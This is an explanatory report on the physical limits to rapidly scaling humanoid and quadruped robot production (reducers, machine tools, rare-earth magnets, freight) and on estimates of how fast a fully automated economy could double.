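The supply of cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring does not limit a faster increase in robot production. For example, the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them.

The ceilings assume that robots of one type get every part in the world, so the real ones are lower. An industrial arm usually has a precision reducer at each of its four to six joints, so the 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 must have used about 3 million reducers, including a large share of the cycloidal ones. If humanoid makers outbid arm makers for reducers, fewer arms will be built. However, Denain and Rivière think their production estimates for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low, because public data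 is scarce, and this would make the ceilings based on those parts too low as well.

The number of reducers a robot needs also depends on its hands. These calculations assume a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) per hand, by Denain and Rivière's count, and they think such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If a robot needed 66 reducers instead of 22, and all the extra ones were strain wave reducers, current output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. Even that might be too many, because fingers need much smaller reducers than existing suppliers mostly make. But warehouse work doesn't require such hands, and the American company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers.

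Reducer production can expand faster than chip production because the gears have to be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres, and cutting them requires precise machine tools but no clean room. Chinese suppliers accept low profit margins, and they work close to the companies that assemble robots, so they can change a design quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock. If there is a shock, they consider growth of 10 to 30 times plausible, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

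Suppliers of another robot part have recently grown at something like this speed. The Chinese company RoboSense sold 282,600 lidar units (laser sensors that measure distance) to robot makers in the first half of 2026, about six times as many as a year earlier, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Lidar depends mostly on electronics, however, whereas a gear grinder can only cut one gear at a time. Growing tenfold over three years means more than doubling every year, which is slower than American fighter production grew during the war. Growing thirtyfold means more than tripling every year. Since the first year goes largely to building new plants, most of that growth would have to fit into two years, and output would have to multiply by about 5.5 in each, faster than in any of the six wartime cases.

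### A surge in demand at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where capable robots arrive at the end of 2027. They expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year by then. If humanoid production accelerated as wartime production did, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates are lower once they account for factories and reducers, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

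| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Achievable | Plausible but harder | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

They call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable". Reaching 5 to 10 million would require reducer makers to expand aggressively and several rounds of factory building to finish on time. Production would exceed 15 million only if things went unusually well, and probably only if the robots had simple hands. Drone production can increase earlier because it depends less on special factories, though propellers and possibly chips would eventually run short.

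The lowest range doesn't really require a surge. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will be doubling about every nine months by the end of 2027. Four more doublings, over three years, would raise it from 200,000 to 3.2 million. So the surge mainly makes the middle range possible. That range follows almost entirely from their guess, for which they give reasons, that reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times.

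Humanoids and quadrupeds would also compete for planetary reducers. Each quadruped needs four, so making 10 million humanoids and 10 million quadrupeds a year would take 100 million reducers. That is 33 times current output, slightly more than the top of Denain and Rivière's range. The world could plausibly make either robot in such numbers by 2030, but making both would be very difficult.

If a humanoid works around the clock at 85 per cent of human speed, it replaces 3.6 full-time workers. The 100,000 humanoids that China expects to make in 2026 could then do the work of at most 360,000 people. By comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million digital workers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would add the equivalent of 36 million workers annually, more than a fifth of the US workforce. Physical labour would then be less scarce, at least where a humanoid can do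 the job.

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which they expect to matter after the first few waves of production, and they don't model an expansion run by a superintelligent AI. Their numbers therefore fit the first years after a breakthrough better than a later period when robots do much of the building. The scenario also assumes that the breakthrough happens. If humanoids still can't do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, nobody will order millions of them.

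Whether 2026 is ahead of Denain and Rivière's path depends on which figure for China is right. If production kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000 for China would mean about 62,000 worldwide if China's share stays at 80%, which is very close to that trend. The ministry's figure of 100,000 would put output well ahead. Chinese companies would then make at least 60,000 in the second half, an annual rate of 120,000, and that rate could pass 200,000 around the middle of 2027, more than six months ahead of the path. But an increase from 40,000 in the first half of 2026 to 60,000 in the second would also mean that production had slowed to doubling about every ten months, close to the pace Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027.

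### Announced capacity

Companies have announced far more robots than they have built. ETV Bharat reported in October 2026, when production began in Fremont, that Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week. That would be about a million a year, more than 60 times the number of humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025. It would take 6 million planetary reducers a year, twice current world production, if Optimus needed as many as Denain and Rivière's model.

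Tesla can't simply buy existing reducers either. According to Таралеж, Musk said that almost all the parts in Optimus are new and have no established supply chain. If so, Tesla's suppliers would have to build much of the capacity from scratch, and a delay in a single part could hold up the whole robot. As of June 2026, Tesla had yet to sell Optimus commercially (Ren, 2026, *China’s EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots*).

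Chinese companies make ambitious announcements too, although they have delivered more. An executive of the carmaker BYD said the company would sell robots through its dealers worldwide, but Ren reports that the executive gave no date for mass production. Internet Info Agency reports that Zhongqing Robotics opened a plant in Shenzhen in May and has sped up to one robot every 15 minutes. At that rate, the line would make about 35,000 robots a year if it ran nonstop, or 8,000 if it ran one eight-hour shift 250 days a year. The plant may also have reached that speed only briefly.

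An announced capacity usually describes what a building could hold or a production line could make at full speed, with every part in stock and a buyer for every robot. RoboFab's target, for example, is at least 20 times its current output. Still, Agibot's 15,000 robots show that some companies have moved past small batches, and forecasters have recently underestimated Chinese output more often than they have overestimated it. Bank of America expects the world to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Reuters. The 2030 figure is just below the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable.

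### Who buys humanoids

Much of the current demand comes from buyers who want to study, train or display humanoids. IFR describes the 7,000 humanoids it counted in 2025 as intended for professional use beyond research and entertainment. But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many were not doing productive work, because their buyers were research institutions or companies that use them to generate data for AI models. Both statements can be true if "intended" refers to the manufacturer's purpose. Carmakers, who were among the first industrial customers, run trials with at most a few dozen robots per plant.

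If Georg Stieler is right that 50 to 70 per cent of the humanoids made in 2026 could end up recording training data, 30,000 to 50,000 of China's 100,000 would be left for all other purposes, including use in laboratories, schools, trade fairs and shop entrances as well as factories. The owners of the robots that record data are paying for a possible future product, and this demand will disappear if the training doesn't work.

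Government support also adds to demand. Zhang Jiaqi reports that China's industry ministry has a programme to test and deploy robots in more than 300 kinds of setting, including warehouses, restaurants and homes, and plans to encourage retailers to host trials. Xinhua mentions that the country's new five-year plan provides for funding and risk-sharing in such industries. It is hard to tell how many robots would sell without this help. A robot supplied for a subsidised trial counts towards production, but the shop that accepts it might not pay full price for one.

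Chinese companies working on AI-powered robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). If the 40,000 humanoids China made in those months had each sold for $30,000, they would have brought in $1.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the financing also covers other robots and software, but it suggests that investors are paying for more of the expansion than customers are. Yicai attributes the investment partly to hopes of stock-market listings, and Таралеж reports that Chinese regulators are already trying to slow the rush of humanoid companies to list.

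Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that mass production has outrun proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. If investors lose patience before the robots pass that test, output could fall as abruptly as tank production did when the orders stopped. But if control software improves in time, some of today's premature factories and reducer lines will be useful, because manufacturers won't have to spend the first year of a surge building them.

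## Machine tools, magnets and freight

A company that wants to make ten times as many reducers has to buy more grinders, and makers of jet engines and turbines want similar machines. The robot factory that buys the reducers also needs a steady supply of motors and magnets, and lorries and ships to deliver them. A shortage of any of these can stop a factory that is otherwise ready to run.

### How a machine tool limits the parts it makes

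A machine tool moves a cutter or a grinding wheel against a piece of metal along a programmed path. A lathe spins the metal, while a milling machine spins the cutter. A machining centre is a milling machine that changes its own cutters, so it can mill, drill and thread a pump housing without anyone moving the part. A grinder removes the last few hundredths of a millimetre with an abrasive wheel.

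A machine tool's slides, screws and bearings position the cutter, so their errors end up in the part. If a slide tilts by two seconds of arc and the cutter is 300 millimetres away, the cut is off by 3 micrometres. If the half-metre steel screw that positions the table warms by one degree, it grows by about 6 micrometres. Either error could spoil a gear for a robot's joint.

Software can correct errors that repeat, such as a screw that is always 4 micrometres too long at the same point. It can't correct errors from vibration or a loose bearing, because they differ from one cut to the next. To get rid of those, builders of precise machines still rely partly on fitters who scrape the slides by hand, measure them and scrape again. Scraping can also make a machine more accurate than the ones that cut its parts, so the accuracy of existing machines is not an absolute limit, but exceeding it takes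 time and skilled people.

Gears for reducers usually need grinding after they are hardened. The maker cuts the teeth in soft steel and then hardens the gear in a furnace, which bends the teeth slightly out of shape. Grinding restores the shape, and a milling machine is a poor substitute.

### Who makes and buys machine tools

World output of machine tools was worth €76.1 billion in 2025, according to *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), a market report by VDW, the German machine tool industry's association. That was 3 per cent less than in 2024 in euros, but 1 per cent more in dollars. The figures are preliminary and exclude parts and accessories.

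| 2025, € billion | Output | Share of world output | Purchases | Share of world purchases | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.2 | 36% | 23.4 | 31% | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 12% | 4.6 | 6% | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Japan | 7.6 | 10% | about 2.5 | 3% | 5.7 | under 1 |
| United States | 6.2 | 8% | 10.2 | 14% | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The Chinese figures are rough. Three months earlier, VDW's *German machine tool industry leveling off* (2026) had put China's output at about €30 billion. Both editions report that China overtook Germany as the largest exporter in 2025.

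Shares by value don't measure how precise the machines are. VDW describes many Chinese exports as "good-enough" machines, and some of the better ones come from Japanese-, German- and Swiss-owned factories in China. China's share is also higher for machines that press and bend metal (44 per cent) than for machines that cut and grind it (32 per cent). Still, China imported €10.6 billion of machine tools in 2012 and less than half that in 2025, which suggests its own builders now meet much of the demand that foreign builders used to meet.

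The United States imports more than half of the machine tools it buys. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that American output would have to grow by 63 to 83 per cent to replace these imports. More than half of the imports' value is in high-end versions of machines that American plants already make. But Sun found no confirmed American volume producer for some kinds of machine, including grinders for small, fine-toothed gears of the sort used in robot joints. In October 2026 the White House declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. It set no tariffs but allowed 180 days for negotiations. Tariffs would encourage American builders in the long run but make new American factories more expensive to equip in the meantime.

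A large increase in robot production would not need an enormous number of grinders. Suppose a humanoid has six planetary reducers with four gears each to grind, and each gear takes two minutes, including loading, for a total of 48 minutes per robot. Ten million robots a year would then need about 8 million hours of grinding, or roughly 1,300 grinders running 6,000 hours a year each. At €1 million apiece, the grinders would cost €1.3 billion, less than 2 per cent of a year's world output of machine tools. The timings and the price are guesses, and the other types of reducer would add to the total, but the example suggests that the world's machine-tool industry is easily big enough. The harder problem is that few firms make this kind of grinder, and they would have to expand very quickly.

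### The queue in 2026

Machine-tool builders had spare capacity in 2025. German plants used only 75.6 per cent of their capacity, against a long-run average of about 88 per cent, so a return to the average would have raised output by about 16 per cent without any new plant. Their output of grinding machines fell by 17 per cent and their output of gear-cutting machines by 14 per cent. One reason is that carmakers and their suppliers now buy only about 23 per cent of German machine tools, down from almost half as recently as 2017. Electric cars have fewer machined parts than petrol cars.

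Other buyers have since filled much of the gap. Aircraft makers took more than a tenth of German output in 2025, and VDW also reports growing demand from defence, medical technology and electronics. Some of the demand comes from AI. American makers of electrical equipment placed their largest orders of the year so far in July 2026, as they expanded the grid and supplied new data centres, according to American Machinist's *US Machine Tool Orders Still Rising*. The data centres that run digital workers therefore compete for machine tools with the factories that would build robots.

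American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* reports that American manufacturers ordered $1.007 billion of machine tools in September 2026, a monthly record and twice as much as a year earlier. A major trade show that month helped raise orders. Manufacturers ordered 3,471 machines at an average of $290,000 each. Buyers had been paying for more automation per machine over the year, but that trend eased in September. The trade association AMT suggests that some buyers may have begun to choose whichever machine they could get soonest. Japanese builders' orders were 42.5 per cent higher in October than a year before, according to RTTNews' *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026).

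Waiting times vary with the product. In July 2026 the chairman of Hiwin, a Taiwanese company, said that its ball screws took an average of five and a half months to deliver and its linear guides three and a half to four, according to *工具機春燕報到…訂單一波波* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. These parts position the moving table of a machine tool, so late deliveries delay the whole machine. Makers of precise ball screws also need ball screws themselves, because their grinding machines contain them. Several Taiwanese machine-tool builders in the same report had enough orders to last until the end of the year, and one until early 2027, which suggests waits of roughly five to eight months. Large special machines take longer. PTG Holroyd, an English company, planned to spend part of 2026 building a grinder for screw rotors up to two metres long and to ship it in early 2027, according to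 Machinery Market.

Machine-tool builders are slow to expand because they remember the last slump. German orders fell by 11 per cent in 2023, 19 per cent in 2024 and 3 per cent in 2025. They rose by 15 per cent at the start of 2026, but in the first quarter the industry still employed 7 per cent fewer people than a year earlier. Many of those who left were retiring, and firms can't quickly replace a fitter with 30 years' experience in scraping slides.

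### How much of a wait is queue

A customer may wait a long time because the item is slow to make or because other customers are ahead. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity for the grid, at 128 weeks. A factory needs only about three months to build one, and the other 115 weeks or so are mostly backlog.

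More capacity shortens only the wait for earlier orders. If the factories doubled their output overnight, a customer who ordered that day would wait about 71 weeks, 58 for the orders ahead and 13 for the transformer itself. With ten times the output, the wait would be about 25 weeks. It could not fall below 13 weeks unless the factories also built each transformer faster, which is difficult because workers have to wind the coils, dry the insulation in an oven and test the finished transformer in that order.

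A backlog can also be smaller than it looks. Buyers who fear a shortage sometimes order from two suppliers and cancel the slower order. A manufacturer that builds a new plant to clear such a backlog may find that buyers have cancelled half the orders, which is another reason to expand cautiously.

Delivery times are a poor guide to how fast an industry could grow if money were no constraint. A grinder with an eight-month delivery time may take only three or four months to build. The eight-month figure applies until builders have expanded, after which the build time is the better guide.

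### Tracing one joint

A humanoid's knee contains a motor, a reducer, bearings, and sensors that measure its angle and force. Each part has its own chain of suppliers.

| Part | What its maker needs | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Gears of the reducer | Hardened steel, a furnace, a gear grinder | Too few grinders cap the number of joints; coarser gears wear faster and make the leg less precise |
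| Bearings | Hard steel rings and balls or rollers, grinders | Common sizes are easy to replace, but a thin bearing made for one design can hold up the joint |
| Motor | Copper wire, thin steel sheet, a winding machine | Other suppliers can often step in, after some redesign and testing |
| Magnets in the motor | Neodymium and other rare earths, presses, furnaces | Production stops when stocks run out; weaker magnets need a bigger motor |

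Bearings in general are plentiful, but a robot's knee may need a type that only a few companies make. Denain and Rivière's total of tens of billions of bearings a year includes those in skateboards and washing machines.

In the short run, a shortage of magnets is more harmful than a shortage of grinders. Grinders are physical capital, so if no new ones arrive, the gear plant can keep producing at its present rate with the ones it has, but it can't expand. Magnets go into the product, so every robot needs new ones, and a plant that runs out has to stop production.

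### China's magnet controls

The strongest permanent magnets combine neodymium, iron and boron. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets stay strong when the motor gets hot. Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are rare earths, a group of metals that are fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate from each other. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets.

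On 4 April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them. Officials could take up to 45 working days to review an application, and a backlog built up. In May China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, roughly three quarters less than a year earlier.

Some factories stopped within about two months. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week in May, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift in Japan from late May. Several European parts suppliers shut production lines around the same time. In April, Musk had told investors that the controls were also holding up Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, which uses these magnets in its arms.

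Exports recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June and 6,100 in August, more than in August 2024. They recovered because China issued more licences after talks with the United States and Europe, and substitutes contributed little. In October China announced much wider controls, covering more elements and some goods that foreign companies make with Chinese materials. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year but kept the April licensing rules.

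Substitutes for rare-earth magnets existed in 2025. BMW and Renault already sold electric cars whose motors use coils of wire in place of magnets. But a carmaker can't put such a motor into an existing model within weeks, because the car also needs different electronics and new tests. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same size. That may be acceptable in a pump, but it makes a robot's arm heavier, and the shoulder then needs a stronger motor to lift it. Some carmakers considered sending motors to China to have the magnets fitted there, because the rules covered magnets but not finished motors.

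New magnet plants take years to build. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American mining company, and to guarantee it a minimum price. The company's large new magnet factory, meant to prevent a repeat of that year's shortage, was due to start up in 2028.

The episode was a fairly mild test, because most car plants kept running and the worst of the shortage lasted only a few months. A complete embargo would have closed far more factories, although it would also have made companies try harder to find alternatives. If a humanoid robot contains 3 kilograms of these magnets, which is a rough guess, 10 million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes, or about five months of Chinese exports at the August 2025 rate.

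### Freight and stocks

Ships, cranes, lorries and warehouses are physical capital too, and they determine how soon a finished part becomes useful. If a robot plant fits 1,000 reducers a day and each takes 30 days to arrive by sea, about 30,000 reducers are always in transit. If the plant doubles its output, another 30,000 have to be in transit, and they contribute nothing until they arrive. In an industry that doubles every six months, a supplier a month away has to make 12 per cent more parts each day than its customers are using that day.

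Aircraft can cut the journey to a few days. Air freight makes sense for reducers, which are small and valuable, but not for the iron castings in a machine tool.

Much of this freight passes through a few narrow passages. The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. VDW reports that this disrupted supplies of aluminium, sulphur, helium and other materials, and that machine-tool builders had to pay more for transport and components. Ships can avoid some blockages by taking a longer route, but if each voyage takes twice as long, moving the same goods requires twice as many ships.

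Stocks of parts give a company time to react when a supplier stops delivering. Car plants did not begin to close until weeks after China's new rules, partly because companies already held magnets they could use. Digital workers could forecast demand better and let a company keep smaller stocks, which would free money and floor space but leave less time to react. It may be wiser to use better forecasts to hold more of a few critical parts and less of everything else.

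Driverless operation could let the existing lorry fleet carry more freight. American law lets a driver drive for up to 11 hours before taking a 10-hour break. A 1,000-mile journey at an average of 55 miles an hour takes 18 hours of driving, so a single driver needs 28 hours, including the break. A driverless lorry could finish in 18 hours, plus any fuel stops, and start another journey immediately.

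So far there are very few driverless lorries. Aurora, an American company, began running them between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 and had reached about 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026. Two or three ordinary long-haul drivers cover that distance in a year. Robots that move goods inside warehouses are far more common. Neither kind of automation helps a busy port much, because the number of cranes and berths limits how many ships can unload.

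### What digital workers can speed up

Digital workers can already help write the programs that guide machine tools. This help is more valuable than it used to be because the industries replacing carmakers as VDW members' customers tend to order smaller batches and more variety. Suppose a machine shop gets an order for 20 housings, and a programmer needs eight hours to prepare a job that takes the machine ten. If a digital worker does the programming in minutes, the customer gets the housings a day earlier. As with faster design of a new pump, faster programming doesn't by itself raise the shop's monthly output. Output grows only if the new program cuts faster or needs fewer trial cuts, or if the machine had been idle for lack of programs.

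Digital workers could also help keep old machines in use. In Germany in 2025, repairs, maintenance and rebuilding held up much better than sales of new machines. A digital worker could measure a 20-year-old grinder's repeatable errors from its test pieces, write corrections for them, and tell a fitter which bearing to replace. For a company facing an eight-month wait for a new grinder, this may be the quickest way to get more good gears.

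When a part is scarce, digital workers can search every supplier's catalogue for an alternative and work out what else in the design has to change. Within days of China's announcement, they could have checked thousands of motors for dysprosium and prepared the licence applications, but officials would still have decided when to grant the licences. Better routing can fill lorries that would have returned empty and send containers to less crowded ports, but it can't add berths at those ports.

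Some of the remaining delays are physical, and more thinking would hardly shorten them. A gear has to stay in the furnace until it is hard, and a ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific. Testing is often the slowest part of a redesign. A digital worker might find a coarser gear that works in the knee joint and needs no grinding, but the robot maker would want to run it under load for several weeks before putting it into ten thousand robots, because simulations are not yet good at predicting wear.

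## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

Grinders, magnets and ships are products of industry, so an industry with enough workers can make more of them. If robots and digital workers did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly machines, buildings and vehicles could produce more of themselves. The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which they could do this if all output went into new capital. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

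### An economy with two industries

In a simple model economy, labour is free and there are two industries, one making steel and the other making machines. Both use the same kind of machine, which contains 10 tonnes of steel. In a year, one machine can make 20 tonnes of steel or assemble two machines. A new machine therefore takes half a machine-year of steelmaking and half a machine-year of assembly, or one machine-year in total.

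If the economy has 100 machines, 50 of them make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year and the other 50 turn it into 100 new machines, a growth rate of 100 per cent a year. New machines start work at once, so growth compounds during the year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, so the number of machines doubles in 0.69 years. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 90 per cent and doubling takes 0.77 years, or about nine months.

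Two equations give the same answer. If the economy builds m machines and s tonnes of steel a year and grows at rate g, then

s = 10m and m = (g + 0.1)(0.5m + 0.05s).

The second bracket is the number of machines in use. The economy has to build enough new machines to increase that number by a fraction g and replace the tenth that wear out. Substituting 10m for s gives g = 0.9.

Each row of the table below makes one change to this economy.

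| Change | Growth rate a year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Poorer ore halves the steel each machine makes | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| Each machine needs a robot that costs a tenth as much to build | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Each machine needs a robot that costs as much as the machine | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Households take half of all output | 0.40 | 1.7 |

Poorer ore lowers the growth rate by a little over a third rather than by half, because assembling the machines takes no longer than before. Consumption lowers it by more than half, because the economy still has to replace every worn-out machine before it can grow.

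### The same calculation for the United States

Binder makes this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series. His main data are input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points.

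The tables describe 398 industries in 2017. For each industry, Binder works out the goods and services it uses up per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it needs, and how much of that capital wears out in a year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value annually and buildings 2 to 4 per cent. He adds roads, water systems and public power companies, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The equation is

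x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of every industry, and A, D and B are tables of what the industries use up, wear out and need as capital. The self-reproduction rate is the g that solves it with some output from every industry. The steel economy is the same problem with two industries.

In Binder's model, spending on robots and computing replaces wages. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. He also assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, though this could be wrong by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. On that assumption, a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. There are no official statistics yet on a large robot industry, so he models one as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical-equipment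 makers.

With these costs included, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if factories keep their current hours. If factories are staffed around the clock, as in a war but with normal stops for maintenance, it doubles in about 0.9 years. The next table shows doubling times in years as Binder adds further costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| | Current hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No stops at all |
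|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average delays of a month for equipment, six months for buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Households consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, output would take 2.1 years to double at current hours instead of 1.2, or 1.5 years with round-the-clock staffing. In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. This is hard to reconcile with his own figures, because output grows about 27-fold in a decade if it doubles every 2.1 years, compared with about 270-fold if it doubles every 1.2 years.

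Household consumption makes the largest difference in the table. Binder uses a standard formula for how much of its output a far-sighted planner would save:

growth rate = (λ − ρ)/η.

λ is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results fit ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. A self-reproduction rate of 0.59 a year then becomes growth of about 0.33. Americans currently consume about four fifths of what they produce, so even this slower path needs far more saving than today. Binder expects competition to push saving up. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the second's production after two years. That is a good argument about rival states, but it's weaker for democracies whose voters have just lost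 their jobs to machines and want some of the output.

An economy that grows this fast would produce a very different mix of goods from today's. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Together with vehicles, metal products and electronics, these industries would make up more than three fifths of output, up from about a tenth now. Robots and data centres would account for less than 2 per cent. Changing the mix that much takes years, so the doubling times in the table apply to an economy that has already made the change.

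Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, with the United States at 1.3. The result is not specific to American industry. Binder found no reliable data for China. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says he would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour relative to capital.

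### Why cheap labour favours simpler machines

Part 1 of the series assumes that firms keep the production methods of 2017, which they chose when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In Part 3, Binder lets firms change their methods. He estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage. Tying up capital would become much more expensive, because a dollar's worth of machinery could otherwise produce most of another dollar's worth within a year.

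Suppose a foundry can clean its castings with a $2 million automated line and one attendant, or with $500,000 of simple tools, such as grinders, and ten workers. Today, with interest and wear totalling 10 per cent a year and wages of $60,000 per worker, the line costs $260,000 a year and the simple tools $650,000. In an economy growing at 80 per cent a year, with interest at the same rate, wear at 5 per cent and robot workers at $4,800 each, the line costs about $1.7 million a year and the simple tools about $470,000. The foundry should then choose ten robots with simple tools over the automated line.

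Machines and buildings would also be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a factory hall built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. A flimsier hall is a better investment because it leaves more steel and concrete for other uses now.

American history supports the argument. Binder finds that the self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with machinery. This raised output per worker, but also the capital needed per unit of output. If labour is nearly free, a steel mill designed as in 1947, with many workers and little machinery, can be better than a modern one.

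Binder's estimates for this economy depend on how many changes he allows. In all of them, he assumes round-the-clock staffing and construction delays as short as those of today's fastest projects.

| Changes to production methods | Growth rate a year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| No offices, driver's cabs or other things that only human workers need | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Also better-run plants, cheaper and shorter-lived capital, more labour-intensive methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 |
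| Cheapest method from five years between 1947 and 2017, no human-only costs, better-run plants, shorter-lived capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 |

Binder's central range is a rate of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. The first row is the best supported, since a factory without people clearly doesn't need facilities such as a canteen, and the others are more speculative. For the upper figures, the AI model Claude estimated, without measurements, how much cheaper each kind of capital could become. The evidence on how readily firms replace workers with machines comes from small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90 per cent. Only 97 of the 398 industries made products similar enough over time for him to compare old and new methods.

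The range of four to eight months also leaves out household consumption. Including it, using the saving formula from Part 1, lengthens the range to roughly seven to fourteen months.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Fast growth would use up the best deposits first, so each further tonne of metal would need more digging and more machinery. Binder tests this effect by raising the capital that mines and wells need. With round-the-clock staffing, making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines ten times as capital-intensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Doing the same to oil and gas lowers it to 0.41.

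Poorer ore is a bigger concern for copper than for any other metal. The average ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent copper and would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and motors, though it makes them somewhat bigger, and both aluminium and iron ore are plentiful. To get dysprosium, which is used in heat-resistant magnets, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, most of which nobody would need.

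Oil would run short much earlier, because building four times today's capital stock with current methods would use up most of the oil. Coal could last far longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly at first. At the costs expected for 2030, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.45 a year with solar power and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, which means doubling in about 1.5 and 1.4 years, before delays and consumption. His summary of Part 1 uses a milder adjustment, in which mines and wells need twice the capital, and the rate stays at 0.70. The lower rows of his table are therefore too optimistic for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels. With solar power and the assumed household consumption, doubling would take three years or more. The solar case also includes only four hours of battery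 storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

Electricity is another reason to doubt the range of four to eight months. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that today's solar plants, counting everything that goes into building them, take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves. An economy that depends on such plants can't double in less than about 1.1 years, however good its other factories are. The economy as a whole would double in about 1.4 years, even without any of the things that only human workers need.

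Better solar technology could remove this limit. Binder sketches a system of very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Even with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line included, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Once the factories and the time to build them are also included, it could double roughly every two weeks. The design relies on a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale, and it has never been built, so the two-week figure is an estimate of what is physically possible, not a forecast for the first decade.

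### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

In their research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated a doubling time of about one year using two shorter methods. Both methods assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that physical technology stays as it is.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what they contain. At the 2022 rate of output, US manufacturing's $5.4 trillion of capital would take about 2.1 years to produce its own value. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, which would lengthen the doubling time, but they think the gain from running day and night would more than offset this. Better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that it is roughly a year or less.

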